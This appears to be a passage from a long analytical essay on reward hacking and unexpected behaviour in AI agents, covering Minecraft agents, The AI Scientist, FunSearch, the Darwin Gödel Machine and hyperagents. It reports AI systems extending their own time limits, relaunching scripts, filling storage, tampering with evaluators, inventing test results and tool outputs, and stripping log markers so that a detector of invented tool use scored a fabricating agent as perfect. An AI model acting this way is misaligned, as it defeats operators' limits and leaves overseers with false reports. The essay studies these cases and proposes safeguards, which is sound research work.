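Baker and colleagues got much better results when they first gave the foundation model extra training on videos of the beginning of the game. The resulting agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80 percent of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. Dharna and colleagues report that it did not develop phantom crafting, and that the researchers thought this was because it had learned to make basic items properly so well that it didn't need the shortcut.

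The rewards show why an agent might then avoid the shortcut. A phantom crafting table earns 1 point, the same as a real one, but only a real table lets the agent go on to make better tools. The rewards for everything up to an iron pickaxe add up to 24 points, so an agent that often gets that far loses much more by making a phantom table than it gains. An agent that has never used a real table has no experience of the later rewards, so the phantom table looks just as good as the real one. The same faulty reward can therefore lead a less skilled agent to exploit it and a more skilled agent to play properly, which is the reverse of what seems to have happened with Motif.

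A simpler fix would be to reward crafting itself. Dharna and colleagues note that the trick did not count as a crafting event in the game. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) describes a reward of this kind for agents that had to make an iron pickaxe. The agents earn points for events such as crafting a table or smelting an ingot, but only for a set number of each, up to a total of 140 points. If the software records crafting correctly, a phantom table should earn no points. The researchers assigned the task, so the work is evidence about rewards, not about agents that choose their own goals.

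Baker and colleagues also saw behavior that no reward had encouraged. Before any reinforcement learning, they gave one version of the model extra training on recordings of people building houses. It then hunted animals for food and raided villages more often. The model had learned to imitate people, and Minecraft players do both, so the change need not reflect a new goal. In another experiment, when the researchers gave a model a written request for a wooden pickaxe while it had the materials for a stone one, it often made the stone one. It seemed to follow what players usually do next more closely than the request. An agent that departs from its instructions may therefore be reproducing a habit from its training data.

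### Groups of agents

Project Sid put between 10 and more than 1,000 language-model agents into Minecraft. The project reports that the agents autonomously developed specialized roles, followed and changed collective rules, and passed on culture and religion. These claims are broader than those Wang and colleagues made for Voyager, because a society might acquire customs that nobody assigned to any member.

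However, Altera had built some of the relevant behavior into the agents. Each agent had about ten modules that ran at the same time, including one that generated goals and another that interpreted how other agents felt. In tests of individual ability, the agents had an average of 17 different items after 30 minutes, but they collected them because Altera had told every agent to be an explorer and gather items. Voyager's agent had also been instructed to collect things.

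In one social experiment, an agent playing a chef had a limited supply of food to give to four hungry characters, who differed in how warmly they treated it. The chef gave more food to the characters it judged to like it best. The task did not require this, but Altera had equipped the chef to track other characters' feelings and was testing whether those feelings would affect its decisions. Language models are also trained on many stories in which people reward their friends. Favoritism was a plausible way to fill in an incomplete instruction, so the agent need not have acquired a new final goal.

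In a larger experiment, Altera placed 50 agents in Minecraft for more than four hours and let them choose what to do and whom to meet. The agents formed lasting likes and dislikes, and introverted agents had fewer connections than others. Altera had given each agent a distinct personality, so the introverts' fewer connections follow fairly directly from the prompts. When Altera removed the social modules, relationships became more neutral overall. This is good evidence that the modules helped produce the relationships. Reading the transcripts alone could not have established how much the modules contributed and how much came from the language model's general knowledge of how people behave.

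The claims about religion and rules are harder to assess this way, because agents can spread a religion they didn't invent or change a rule that somebody else wrote. To show that a convention arose without being assigned, researchers would need to check that it was absent from the initial prompts, personalities and messages. They could then repeat the simulation with different personalities or a different language model. If the same convention kept appearing in one model's societies but not in another's, training would be a likely source. If it varied between runs of the same model, the agents' interactions probably mattered more.

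Some conventions could also begin as mistakes. Project Sid gives the example of an agent that says it is eating a bagel when it has no food. The statement becomes part of the agent's later prompts, and the agent may then conclude that it doesn't need to eat. Other agents in a group can accept and repeat such a claim. A researcher might later find a widely shared belief that nobody designed and no agent set out to establish.

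*Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes similar behavior in other groups of language-model agents, including agents that volunteer to help one another and agents that conform to the group. Both tendencies have an obvious source in training, since developers train language models on human conversation and usually train them further to be helpful. Even if the agents' willingness to cooperate and conform is predictable, the particular custom a group settles on may not be.

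## The AI Scientist and its edited time limit

Voyager's programs could do little more than control a player in a game, but a research agent writes programs for a real computer, where a script can start other programs or fill a disk. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that chose machine-learning experiments, ran them and wrote papers about the results. When some of its experiments ran out of time, it edited the code to extend the time limit. Dharna and colleagues retell this under the heading "The AI Scientist Breaks Out of Constraints". The published evidence also fits a more ordinary explanation, that the system responded to a timeout error by raising the limit, as a programmer might.

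### What people fixed and what the system chose

Lu and colleagues, at the Tokyo company Sakana AI and universities in Britain and Canada, began each run with a template. Each template contained a small experiment that already worked, such as training a language model on Shakespeare, along with code for plotting the results and an empty layout for a paper. They also wrote templates for diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic samples, and for grokking, in which a neural network suddenly starts to generalize long after learning its training examples. They chose the datasets and supplied one or two sample ideas.

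A language model did the rest. Its instructions cast it as an ambitious PhD student who wanted to publish a significant paper.

1. The model proposed about 50 ideas, each with a plan for an experiment and its own ratings for interest, feasibility and novelty.
2. It searched Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and dropped ideas that were too similar to existing work.
3. Aider, a coding assistant that uses a language model to edit files, changed the template's experiment script to test an idea. A separate program ran the script and returned the results. Aider could run up to five experiments per idea, and could retry up to four times if a run failed or timed out.
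4. Aider took notes, edited the plotting script and wrote the paper section by section.
5. GPT-4o reviewed the paper, using the guidelines of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

A batch of 50 ideas took about 12 hours on eight graphics processors, and each paper cost roughly $10 to $15.

The system therefore chose its own hypotheses, code, measurements and plots, within a topic that people had set. Lu and colleagues found that it often proposed very similar ideas in different runs, and even with different language models. One exception was a generated paper that tried to explain grokking through compression. Dharna and colleagues report that a human researcher later published the same line of research independently. Lu and colleagues had thought the idea particularly interesting but the execution poor. The paper measured compression only by counting the network's larger parameters,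 and it included an invented plot.

The system was meant to be open-ended, with reviews of finished papers guiding the next ideas, but in the reported experiments Lu and colleagues saved time by generating the ideas without waiting for the reviews. They also did not train the language models on the results. The hide-and-seek agents discovered their exploits over many rounds of rewarded practice, but the AI Scientist had no such practice from which to learn that a longer time limit would help. Any tendency to raise time limits came from its models' earlier training or from the situation the researchers had put them in.

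### Four incidents

In one run, Aider added a command that made the experiment script start another copy of itself, and each new copy did the same. The screenshot in Dharna and colleagues' account shows that the command used Python's os.system function, which waits for the new program to finish before continuing. Earlier copies would therefore have stayed in memory while later ones started. The number of Python processes grew until somebody had to intervene.

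In another run, the system saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model being trained, after every update, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. Researchers usually save checkpoints only occasionally. For example, saving a 100-megabyte model after each of 10,000 updates would fill a terabyte.

The system also sometimes imported unfamiliar Python libraries. Lu and colleagues list this as a safety concern but do not name the libraries or report any damage. Nobody on the project has checked the code in such a library, even if it is a sensible choice.

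When some experiments exceeded the time limit, The AI Scientist tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In the case Dharna and colleagues illustrate, it changed the limit from two hours to four.

Lu and colleagues also describe a helpful surprise. They had forgotten to create a results folder in the grokking template, which caused an error. Every run that produced a paper had found and fixed the mistake, though nobody had asked the system to do so. Because the fix served their purpose, the researchers counted it as a benefit of having few guardrails.

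The relaunch has a simple explanation in the instructions. Lu and colleagues told Aider that after each change, "we will run the command", and gave the command for running the experiment script. They added in capital letters that the proposed change "must use this command format". They meant that the script had to keep working when their own program ran it, but a reader could easily think that the change itself should include the command. Sakana AI published screenshots of the relaunch and the time-limit edit. In the first, the model explained that its addition would start the next experiment automatically when the current one finished. The researchers' program already did this, but the model's explanation fits a misreading of the instructions much better than an attempt to make copies of itself.

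The checkpoints are even harder to interpret as a strategy. Bostrom argues that capable agents are likely to pursue resources as an intermediate goal because resources help them achieve their ends. The system's thousands of nearly identical checkpoints used up storage without helping the experiment or the paper.

### Where the time limit was

Lu and colleagues' published instructions specified how many runs Aider could use and prohibited adding command-line arguments, but did not mention time. The system encountered the limit in an error message, which showed that a run had timed out after 7,200 seconds (two hours). Its stated plan was to edit the experiment script to increase the limit or handle timeouts.

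The AI Scientist changed only the experiment script, which Lu and colleagues had asked it to edit. The program that controlled the AI Scientist, calling the language model and launching the experiments, was in separate files. Sakana AI's announcement nevertheless describes the system as "modifying and launching its own execution script", which suggests that it had broken into that program. Unlike the AI Scientist, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a later coding agent, does rewrite its own code.

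The edit could have gained time only if the experiment script, rather than the program that launched it, enforced the limit. In the code that Lu and colleagues released, the launching program stops the script after two hours, so a four-hour limit inside the script would not extend the run. The edit in the screenshot, however, changed a check inside the script that compared the current time with the script's starting time. The released templates also record the starting time, but only to measure how long training takes.

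An earlier template may have enforced the limit inside the script. If so, the edit would have doubled the available time, and the researchers would have put their limit in a file they had told the system to change. Aider may instead have written the check itself during an earlier attempt, perhaps to stop cleanly before the launching program cut the run off. The edit would then have relaxed a limit the system had set for itself, while the real one stayed at two hours. The screenshots do not seem to match any run in the released logs, so the published record does not show which explanation is correct.

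The accounts also differ on how well the researchers had contained the system. In 2024, Lu and colleagues wrote that it had "minimal direct sandboxing", and recommended that users run it in a container, restrict its internet access and limit its storage. For the 2026 collection, they told Dharna and colleagues that it had run "within a controlled sandbox" and that they "gave it a two-hour budget". The two papers share some authors, including Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, so a misunderstanding by outsiders does not explain the difference.

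The earlier description is more reliable because Lu and colleagues wrote it closer to the events, and because it explains how one experiment could take up nearly a terabyte of storage and another could keep starting processes until a person stepped in. "Gave it a budget" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that they told the system how long it had or only that they stopped its programs after two hours. The published instructions support the second meaning.

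### Evading a limit or fixing an error

Lu and colleagues describe the longer time limit as a way of bypassing a constraint the experimenters had imposed, and compare it with the evolved programs in Lehman and colleagues' collection. After an error message showed that its experiment had been stopped at two hours, the system tried to extend the limit. They report that it did this in more than one case. An operator who sets a limit to share a machine fairly or control costs would object to this even if the system meant no harm.

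A programmer might also raise the time limit for innocent reasons. Timeouts are often arbitrary defaults, and raising one is a common fix when a legitimate job takes longer than expected. The system had to compare its results with a baseline that people had already run, so shortening the experiment by training for fewer steps could have made the comparison unfair. Nobody had told the system that the two-hour limit was a rule.

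The second reading is more convincing for this incident because it assumes only that the system was doing the task in the file it had been given. Even on this reading, the behavior is not safe, since a system that treats every obstacle as a fault to fix will sometimes remove one that somebody put there on purpose. But the reading affects the remedy. If the problem was a missing instruction, adding one might solve it, whereas a system that deliberately evaded limits would need a barrier it could not change.

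Under either reading, the longer limit would help complete an experiment, which was part of the task. One could call extra running time an intermediate goal, since the system's stated plan included getting it. There is no sign that the system tried to get more time for any other purpose.

A controlled experiment could distinguish between the readings. Researchers could trigger the same timeout many times with one slow script and one language model, varying only what the model is told. In one version, the model would receive only the error message. In the other, its instructions would say that the two-hour limit is fixed because other people need the machine, and that it must shorten the run instead. If the model extended the limit in, say, 40 of 100 attempts without the explanation and in none with it, the likely cause would be that it had not been told the rule. If it still extended the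 limit in 40 attempts with the explanation, it would be disregarding a rule it had been given.

The researchers could then move the limit to a place the script could not reach and see whether the model tried other ways around it. A model that understood the rule but was evading it might start a background process that would outlast the timeout, or leave the change out of its notes. A model that was only fixing an error would be more likely to report that it could not finish in time. The researchers would also need a version of the test in which the user permitted longer runs, to check that the model could tell when they were allowed and when they were prohibited.

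Another problem in the project offers some indirect evidence that clearer instructions can help. An early writing prompt told the system always to include ablation studies, which test a method by removing one part at a time. When the system lacked the computing power to run them, it sometimes invented a whole table of results, partly because the prompt demanded them anyway. Lu and colleagues say they resolved this by telling it to include only results it had directly observed. The new instruction helped, but the system still invented numbers in later tests.

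### Beel and colleagues' evaluation

Beel, Kan and Baumgart independently tested the system in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025). They asked it for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, which predict what a user will like. Their template used FunkSVD, a simple algorithm, and MovieLens-100k, a standard set of film ratings. They supplied two sample ideas, and the system generated ten more, with GPT-4o as its language model.

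Five of the twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. Those that ran often gave illogical or misleading results. One experiment aimed to save energy, but the system reported better accuracy from a method that used more computing resources. Given how often it failed at simpler tasks, the system more likely lost track of the experiment's purpose than swapped the assigned goal for one it preferred.

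The system also judged novelty poorly. It accepted micro-batching, a well-established technique for training on a few examples at a time, as a new idea. Its literature search relied on keywords, and its papers cited a median of five works. Only 5 of the 34 citations were to work from 2020 or later. Some manuscripts had missing figures or repeated sections, and one still contained the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Several contained made-up numerical results.

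Beel and colleagues also expected the system to be more autonomous, assuming that a prompt would be enough, but they had to write a working experiment in the format it required. The system then changed the experiment only modestly, adding an average of 8 percent more characters with each iteration. They still considered it remarkable that the system could produce a complete paper for $6 to $15 with about three and a half hours of human work. They compared the paper's quality to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline.

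This small test used one language model from 2024 and one research topic, so the failure rate may not hold elsewhere. Lu and colleagues' own completion rates varied widely by model and template. With the diffusion template, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed experiments for 38 of the 49 ideas it judged novel, compared with 17 of 41 for GPT-4o. With the language-model template, GPT-4o did better, completing 30 of 44 while Claude completed 20 of 50.

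A system that often makes mistakes will sometimes make one that looks strategic. Lu and colleagues found that a few of The AI Scientist's language-model experiments "effectively cheat" by leaking information about later text. A language model is scored on how well it predicts the next character, so a model that can see that character gets an excellent score without learning anything. Such a leak can be an ordinary programming error, and human researchers make it too. The AI Scientist also described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3 percent improvement, on a measure where lower is better. It was probably not trying to deceive readers, because it printed both numbers, which reveal the error.

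Its evaluator could miss such faults. On 500 papers submitted to ICLR, another major conference, the automated reviewer recommended accepting 31 percent of those that the conference had rejected. The comparable rate for human reviewers, from a NeurIPS experiment, was 17 percent. The automated reviewer could not process figures either, or obtain the missing evidence. Reading the code remained the best check, and Lu and colleagues advised users to do this before trusting any result.

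### Version 2 and the 2026 paper

Version 2, which appeared in 2025, could work without a template. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes both modes. In the template-free mode, a person supplies a broad theme and the system writes its own first script. It then searches a tree of experiments, where each branch is a modified version of an earlier script. The system first gets a basic version working, then tunes its settings, carries out the main research plan and runs ablations. The best script from each stage becomes the starting point for the next.

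This gives the system more freedom than version 1 and adds selection. A script that scores well because of a bug may beat a correct one and pass the bug on to later stages, much as a faulty fitness function favors the creatures that exploit it. Yamada and colleagues do not report that this happened, but they found that the automated reviewer gave papers higher scores when the system could try more experiments. Extra computing time therefore helps the system score better on their measure of quality, even though nobody trained it to seek more time.

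The reviewer was still lenient. On papers from 2025, which were too recent to have been in its training data, it accepted 52 percent of those that the conference had rejected and rejected 17 percent of those it had accepted. Averaging its success rates on the two groups gives

(48% + 83%) / 2 ≈ 66%,

the same as the figure for human reviewers. The average hides the fact that it let through about half of the weaker papers. Its scores are reasonable evidence that papers improved, but poor evidence that any particular paper was sound.

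Yamada and colleagues therefore also asked human reviewers. They submitted three generated papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on ideas that had failed to improve deep learning. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, and the organizers said they would probably have accepted it on those scores. The workshop accepted about 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent for the main conference, and Yamada and colleagues judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. They did not edit any text or code, but they picked the most promising outputs at every stage. The result shows what the system could produce with human selection, but it is little evidence of the quality of its average paper.

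The researchers added safeguards around publication for this experiment. They obtained permission from the conference, the workshop's organizers and a university ethics board. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. The researchers decided in advance to withdraw any AI-generated paper that was accepted, so as not to set a precedent before scientists had agreed on rules for such work. These measures protected the reviewers and the scientific record, but would not have prevented technical problems such as a script filling a disk.

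### How later systems enforce run limits

In version 2, the instructions in the public code include a time limit for the model's script, one hour by default. A separate process runs the script and interrupts it at the limit. Version 2 adapted its tree search from AIDE, an agent built for machine-learning competitions, which handles time in the same way. The released version 1 also stopped scripts from outside, but its model learned about the limit only by exceeding it. If a model in version 2 tried to extend its time, the attempt would be harder to attribute to a missing instruction. An outside limit is also more important in version 2 because it works without templates, so the model writes the entire script and could leave out any check meant to be in it.

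If an outside timer stops only the process it started, other processes that the script has launched may keep running, including copies of the script if it relaunched itself. To prevent this, the timer must stop the whole group of processes, or the operator must run the experiment in a container and shut that down.

A container can also deal with the other incidents. A cap on the number of processes would have ended the relaunching early, and a storage quota would have stopped the checkpoints well before they reached a terabyte. Lu and colleagues recommended blocking internet access except for Semantic Scholar. This would prevent a script from downloading an unfamiliar library, but not from using one already installed. Beel and colleagues published a container definition with their version of the experiments so that others could reproduce them. The permissions an operator gives that container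 determine whether it also limits what a script can do.

These limits restrict processes, storage and network access, but not the choice of research question. Under them, the system could still have repaired the missing results folder by editing the experiment script, as it did. Locking that script would have prevented the harmful edits, but also the useful repair and the experiments themselves.

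## Program search and coding agents that rewrite themselves

The AI Scientist edited its experiment scripts but not the program that called its language model. FunSearch and the Darwin Gödel Machine also use a language model to change programs, and an evaluator scores the results. FunSearch changes short mathematical functions, while the Darwin Gödel Machine changes the code of the agent that makes the changes. A false score in the Darwin Gödel Machine can therefore affect how the system works from then on.

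### FunSearch and the cap-set problem

Google DeepMind built FunSearch, published in 2023, to test whether a language model could discover anything new. Dharna and colleagues describe its work on the cap-set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. In the usual version, every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, and three different points form a line if their coordinates in each position add up to a multiple of three. The two-dimensional grid has nine points, and the largest such set has four, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Each extra dimension triples the number of points, so trying every set soon becomes impossible.

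In FunSearch, the language model writes a priority function, a short program that gives each point a number, instead of producing a set directly. A fixed program uses these numbers to build a set, and the evaluator checks the result. The language model then alters the more successful functions, and the cycle repeats.

FunSearch led to the largest improvement in 20 years to the lower bound on the size of cap sets. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that he was surprised because the language models were simple and had no advanced knowledge of the problem. The researchers also contributed by reading some high-scoring functions. They noticed that the code referred to positions only by their remainder after division by four, which gives the same priority to points that differ only by certain rotations of their coordinates. They restricted the search to sets with this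 symmetry, and FunSearch quickly found much larger ones.

FunSearch also produced functions that interfered with its evaluator. Over time, Novikov's team saw evolved functions alter their own inputs, change variables that other code relied on, and guess at commands in the available software libraries. Some functions returned a type of number that the evaluator did not expect. Others returned degenerate answers that the scoring code handled badly, such as lists of identical entries. One program located the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to one that was easier to match. A GenProg variant had used a similar exploit, deleting the stored answers.

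The memory exploit probably comes from a different task, since nobody knew the largest cap set and the evaluator had no correct answer to store. Novikov does not say how often such attempts occurred or how many raised a score. The attempts don't cast doubt on the cap-set result, because mathematicians can check the sets without trusting the code that produced them.

### Why programs have more routes to a false score

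Novikov thinks a search for code is probably more prone to reward hacking than a search for "more restricted classes of objects" if the evaluator has to run the code to judge it. This is his impression rather than a measurement, but there is good reason to expect it.

Suppose FunSearch had represented each set in eight dimensions as a list of 3⁸ = 6,561 ones and zeros, with a one for each point in the set. The evaluator would count the ones and check for lines. A list doesn't run any code during evaluation, so it could get a false score only if the evaluator made an error on that list, such as failing to check some of the lines.

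A program that shares memory with its evaluator may be able to change the inputs, the correct answer or the scoring code before the evaluator sees its output. The score then depends on what the program did while running as well as on what it returned. The designer has to protect every file, variable and library the program can reach.

Fixed-length designs can still get false scores. In Punch's experiment, each design was only a list of carbon atom positions, but a design with all the atoms collapsed to a single point scored well because the energy model was wrong. A program can exploit this kind of error by returning an answer the evaluator misjudges, and it can also interfere with the evaluation itself.

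A designer can block many of the extra routes by running each program in isolation and passing only its answer to the evaluator. In the cap-set problem, the evaluator would again receive only a list. This is harder when the researcher wants to judge how a program behaves, such as whether a coding agent tests its work as it is supposed to. The evaluator then needs a record of the agent's behavior, which the agent's own code may write.

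### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that can rewrite any of its own code, including the code responsible for learning. It makes a change only after proving that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that such proofs are impossible in practice. For example, a new testing tool might seem certain to help a coding agent but could confuse it, depending on how the agent's language model was trained.

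The system therefore makes the change without a proof and measures the new agent on a coding benchmark. This is practical but gives a much weaker guarantee than a proof, which would cover every situation its assumptions allow rather than only the benchmark's tasks. Neither method would help with a badly chosen measure, since a Gödel machine could also prove that an unwanted change improves its score.

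The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one agent, a Python program that calls Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The language model itself never changes, but the system can rewrite the instructions, tools and procedures around it. For SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, each round works as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from its archive of agents.
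2. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent implements the proposal in its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most successful agents attempt another 140.
5. The system adds the child to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

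The fourth step matters because an agent can easily damage itself. Only 51.3 percent of the agents in the SWE-bench run could still edit code.

The system chooses parents at random, but gives more weight to agents that score well and have few children. If α is the share of tasks an agent solved and n is the number of its children that can edit code, its weight is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

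Suppose one agent solved 50 percent of the tasks and has four working children, while another solved 30 percent and has none. The first has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and the second has about 0.12 × 1 = 0.12. The weaker agent is slightly more likely to become a parent because the system has explored fewer of its possible descendants. The system excludes agents with perfect scores from selection because their scores cannot improve.

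### Gains, ablations and the role of the archive

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20 percent for the starting agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent. The original editing tool could only show or overwrite a whole file, and the system added ways to view part of a file and replace a specific piece of text. It also changed the agent to make several attempts at a task and use a language model to choose the best one.

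Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. In one version, the starting agent made every change, so later agents never used their improvements to modify other agents. Another kept no archive and always built on the latest working agent. A third kept the archive but always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
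| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| No archive | 23% | 14% |
| Always picks the best agent | 39.7% | 30% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad change left the system with a worse agent to build on. In the full SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

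Self-improvement also helped, but most of the gain did not require agents that had become better at changing agents. The version in which the starting agent made every change still gained 19 of the 30 percentage points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. This comparison is rough because the published figures seem to come from a single run of each version. A SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

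The Polyglot score of 38 percent also overstates the winning agent's ability, because the system picked the agent for its results on the same 50 tasks. Some of that score was probably luck, which is likely whenever a search picks the highest of many noisy scores. On the full benchmark, the agent solved 30.7 percent of the tasks, still a substantial gain over the starting agent's 14.2 percent.

The agents might also have memorized answers, because o1 saw SWE-bench's private tests when it diagnosed failures. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no sign of this. The best SWE-bench agent also solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot, which it had never attempted during the search. Memorized answers would not explain that result, so it is good evidence that the agent's tools were better. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its language model, the same agent solved 59.5 percent of a set of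 SWE-bench tasks, while the starting agent with that model solved 19 percent. The agent developed on Polyglot had a much smaller advantage with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solving 36.8 percent of that benchmark compared with 35.6 percent for the starting agent.

### A perfect score for the wrong reason

Claude sometimes invented a tool's output without using the tool, a problem that arose when the record of earlier tool use had grown very long. In an example from the paper's appendix, it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds and explained what each had checked, although it had not run any. Sakana AI's own account of the project, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, adds that the invented text became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its code as if it had passed.

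Zhang and colleagues tried to use the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop Claude from making up tool use. Each new agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could earn up to 2 points on each. It earned one point if Claude had not made up any tool use, and a second if the agent had also used tools in every call to Claude. The agent's score was its average over the three tasks.

To detect invented tool use, the researchers had the agent's code write markers in its log whenever it actually used a tool. Claude could see these markers and copied them when it imitated a tool call, so markers in Claude's own text were a sign that it had invented the call. The researchers hid the detector's code from the agents and instructed them not to change the markers.

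In a run of 150 rounds, agent 96 scored 1.67, which an agent could reach, for example, by earning both points on two tasks and one on the third. Its ancestors had improved the log and tried several remedies, such as deleting text about tool use when no tool had run. Agent 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to the starting agent. In the second change, its parent had rewritten the log in a new format that left out the markers. Without them, the detector could not catch Claude inventing tool use, so the score was perfect even though the problem remained.

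The researchers hid the detector from the agents, but the agents could still alter the markers it relied on. Hiding it was still worthwhile, because the researchers found that agents exploited the score more often when they could read the code that computed it. It would have been safer for the tools, or the sandbox around them, to keep a separate record that the agents could not edit. Zhang and colleagues make the related suggestion that future systems might include an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and stop the rest.

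It is unclear whether the parent removed the markers to defeat the detector. The new log still recorded each tool's name, input and result, and a comment in the code described the change as a switch to a structured format. A programmer tidying the log might have done the same. But the parent had been instructed to leave the markers alone, so a missing rule cannot explain this change, though it might explain the AI Scientist's longer time limit. The parent either disregarded the instruction or failed to see that the new format violated it. The system would have given the child a perfect score in either case.

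Sakana AI writes that the system removed the markers "in some cases", while the paper's appendix describes only agent 114. Neither account includes how often this happened. It would be useful to rerun the experiment with a detector that does not depend on markers and count how often the agents still change the log. If they changed it just as often, the edits would look more like ordinary tidying.

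### What a lineage record can reveal

Agent 114 had the highest score in the archive, but a perfect score after only two changes was suspicious. Sakana AI credits the discovery of what the agent had done to the lineage record, which links every agent to its parent and shows how their code differs. The two changes involved little code, and one of them plainly removed the markers.

Lineage records make false scores easier to find because a researcher can locate the point where a score jumped and read the change made there, without having to understand the whole program. If that change turns out to be an exploit, the record also shows which later agents inherited it. Lenat reported finding Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic by inspecting the rule itself, without such a record to narrow the search.

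The record is less useful when a score rises gradually, because no single change stands out. It also covers only the code. Claude's invented test results appeared in the logs of individual runs, and an agent could produce more of them without any change to its code. Someone also has to read the record, which is manageable for 150 agents but would be difficult for a system that produced thousands of long changes a day. The agents must not be able to edit the record, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine the archive was in the fixed part of the system.

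The researchers also ran the agents in sandboxes with strict time limits and monitored changes to the agents' code. They report no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior. The sandboxes limited what an agent could do to other computers, but they could not have prevented agent 114's false score, because the agent only had to change its own code to remove the markers.

### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the instructions that o1 used to diagnose weaknesses. Its designers had written them, and they were about coding. This was reasonable for a coding agent, because rewriting itself is a coding task, so getting better at coding should also make it better at rewriting itself. This reasoning does not apply to an agent that gets better at a task unrelated to coding, such as writing poetry.

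In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this part of the method editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the assigned work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including its own code. The first meta agent's only instruction was to modify any part of the code. It also had access to earlier agents and their results.

The researchers tested hyperagents on two new tasks: predicting whether machine-learning conferences had accepted particular papers, and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk forward during the search, but raise its torso as high as possible in the final test. The table shows median scores on the final tests over five runs.

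| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, fixed meta agent | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The improvement on paper review is exaggerated because the starting agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format, so some of the early progress was learning the format. Hyperagents also did not beat the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine by a statistically significant margin, but they did not need to be adapted by hand, which is the clearer result.

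To test whether the meta agents had learned anything general, the researchers gave hyperagents from these runs a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. For 50 rounds, the meta agent could improve the task agent but not itself. The best resulting agents scored 0.630, while the original meta agent produced a median score of 0. Transferring only the meta agent gave an improvement of 0.620, compared with 0.100 for transferring only the task agent, so the procedure for improving agents was the more useful part.

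That does not show that improvement would keep accelerating, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. When they let the meta agents change too and ran the search for 200 rounds, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and new ones reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier experience seems to have provided a head start more than a higher limit.

Some hyperagents added features that nobody had requested. One wrote a program to record scores and calculate whether they were rising. Another feature was a memory that stored the system's conclusions and plans for later rounds. These surprises were welcome and probably help explain why the meta agents remained useful on a new task.

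The memory also records a failed attempt at improvement. After a change to the paper-review instructions, accuracy fell from 61 to 52 percent and the agent accepted 94 percent of papers. The system noted that it had overcorrected and wrote stricter criteria for rejecting papers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on such systems, describes the difficulty of controlling an open-ended process so that it keeps improving rather than degenerating. The decline was visible here because the score was fixed. If the agent had also been able to rewrite the score, it might have recorded the same change as a success.

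### Safety measures and the effect of a false score

Zhang and colleagues ran the hyperagents in containers with no general access to outside networks and with limits on time, memory and computing power. They logged and published every instruction, tool call and code change. The agents could not edit the evaluator, the task data or the language model, and in the main experiments they could not edit the rule for choosing parents either. The researchers also withheld the final test tasks. They acknowledge that this prevents agents from copying the test answers but not from gaming the scores used during the search.

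Such a false score could affect selection more here than in the original Darwin Gödel Machine. The original rule compares each agent's score with a fixed midpoint of 0.5, while the newer rule uses the average of the three highest scores so that selection adapts as the agents improve. Suppose the top three agents each score 0.6 and have the same number of children. If one then gets a false score of 0.9, the midpoint rises from 0.6 to 0.7. The performance part of that agent's weight becomes 0.88, and that of each of the other two falls from 0.5 to 0.27. The agent with the false score is then more than three times as likely as either of the others to become a parent. If the midpoint had stayed at 0.6, it would have been about twice as likely.

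This example is a calculation, not an observed result, and the penalty for having many children would gradually reduce the advantage. But it shows why finding a false score early matters. By the time somebody reads the lineage record, many of the newest agents may descend from the one that exploited the score.

### Whether a new method of improvement brings new ends

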